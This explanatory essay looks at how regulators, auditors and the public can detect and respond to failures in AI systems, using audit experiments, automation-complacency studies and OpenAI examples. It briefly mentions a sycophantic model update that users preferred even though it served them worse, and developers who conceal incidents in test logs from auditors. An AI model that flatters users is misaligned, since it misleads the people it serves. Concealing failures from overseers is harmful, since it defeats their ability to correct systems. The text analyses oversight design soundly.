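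Regulators can detect a slow decline in an AI system by adding up its errors over many months, even when no single month looks alarming. Suppose a medical chatbot normally makes 20 serious errors a month, and the true rate rises to 23. Monthly counts vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 23 looks ordinary. Over a year, however, a regulator would expect 240 errors and see about 276. The standard deviation for a year is about 15.5, so the excess of 36 is more than twice the usual variation. This comparison works only if the number and difficulty of the questions stay the same.

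The regulator can then choose its response using the pyramid of sanctions that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). It starts with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the company doesn't improve, and can finally suspend or cancel the company's licence. When the company reforms, the regulator moves back down. The threat of losing its licence gives a company a reason to cooperate early, so the regulator should seldom need to carry it out.

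Australia's Department of Finance took roughly this approach with McNair yellowSquares, a market research supplier, although it started high up the pyramid. The department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) says it suspended McNair from a panel of approved suppliers in August 2024. An external investigator blamed an employee who had broken company policy. McNair dismissed the employee, its managing director resigned, and it introduced spot checks by supervisors. The department lifted the suspension after a year but planned to meet regularly with the company once it won new work.

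A company may not win back customers even after officials forgive it. PwC Australia agreed not to bid for federal work after a scandal over leaked government tax plans, and that agreement ended in July 2025. The Department of Finance's *PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Australia* (2026) shows that, by early 2026, the company had won no contracts through competitive tenders since the department finished its review. Lasting distrust may be one reason, but PwC had also sold its government consulting business in 2023.

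The pyramid suits AI less well where companies hold no licence that regulators could withdraw. It also depends on the regulator being able to tell whether a company has improved. A company that conceals its failures would stay at the base, where the regulator treats it as cooperative.

### Oversight when a company may be hiding something

Audits can uncover what a company conceals, but their accuracy depends heavily on who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that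 a plant had met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

The evidence from Gujarat is strong, though a smokestack is easier to measure than an AI model. It suggests that letting developers choose their auditors, as voluntary agreements tend to do, could undermine the audits. OpenAI backed four Californian bills in 2026, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Standards help, but the Gujarat auditors had official credentials when they reported false figures.

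An auditor also needs to choose which records to see. Suppose a developer has 200 test logs and is hiding a serious incident in five of them. An auditor who reads 20 at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five, and an auditor who reads 60 has an 84% chance. If the developer picks the logs, the chance may be zero. OpenAI limited outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach to a few weeks of events, so they could examine those weeks closely but couldn't check the earlier warnings.

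Reading a random 20 of 200 logs gives only a 10% chance of finding a single hidden incident, but employees often know where to look. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees had exposed 17% of alleged frauds at large American companies, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the financial markets regulator. Employees came forward more often in industries where the law could reward them with money. Protection from dismissal is therefore probably the least that whistleblowers need, because they may also give up their careers.

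Overseers also need legal powers that cover the right company. When a Deloitte report for a Canadian province turned out to contain suspect references, the province's accounting body decided it couldn't investigate because, according to Canadian Accountant, the province had hired Deloitte Inc. and not Deloitte LLP. An AI law that covers only the company selling a model could leave a similar gap if a sister company trains it.

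### When success makes people careless

Sometimes the problem is too much trust. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on people who stop checking machines that usually work. They found complacency among experts as well as beginners, mostly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it.

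In a classic experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied.

Studies of AI have found similar effects. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice on job applications. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was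 correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced were right 80% and 20% of the time.

A more accurate system can let more errors through if its users check it less. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and its user checks every answer and catches every error. A new version makes only ten errors in 1,000 answers, so the user starts to check one answer in ten. On average, nine errors now go unnoticed.

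When people trust a system too much, a visible failure can help by lowering their trust to the level the system deserves. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* by letting some trainees experience an automated aid's failures during practice. These trainees later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail, but some still followed wrong advice.

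Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. Hospitals and software companies could also plant known errors in AI output, as long as somebody removed them before they did harm. A planted error would correct excessive trust with much less harm than a real accident. They would need to tell staff in advance, or the test could look like a deception.

### Whether trust repair is just public relations

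Some people think all of this is image management. In September 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a voluntary slowdown while closing new sign-ups to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. A sceptic could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI was presenting a slowdown it needed anyway as a responsible choice.

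A company can sometimes restore trust without changing anything. In Pareek's experiment, a message about an update was enough to raise trust above its original level. Restoring trustworthiness requires the system or the company to become more reliable or more honest. A company can do that and still be distrusted, because people who have stopped using a product don't see it improve.

The sycophantic update shows why a company shouldn't use customers' approval as its measure of success. Users in the trial liked a model that was worse for them. If OpenAI had used the same ratings to judge its return to the old version, it might have concluded that the old version was worse.

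Outsiders can judge whether a reform is more than publicity partly by how much effort and money it takes, and by whether they could discover that it hadn't happened. An apology takes little of either. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used, an expense that would make little sense as publicity alone. But outsiders can't easily check that estimate.

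Critics can test a specific public commitment more easily than a vague promise to take safety more seriously. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could make a specific accusation because the law requires developers to publish their safety rules and follow them.
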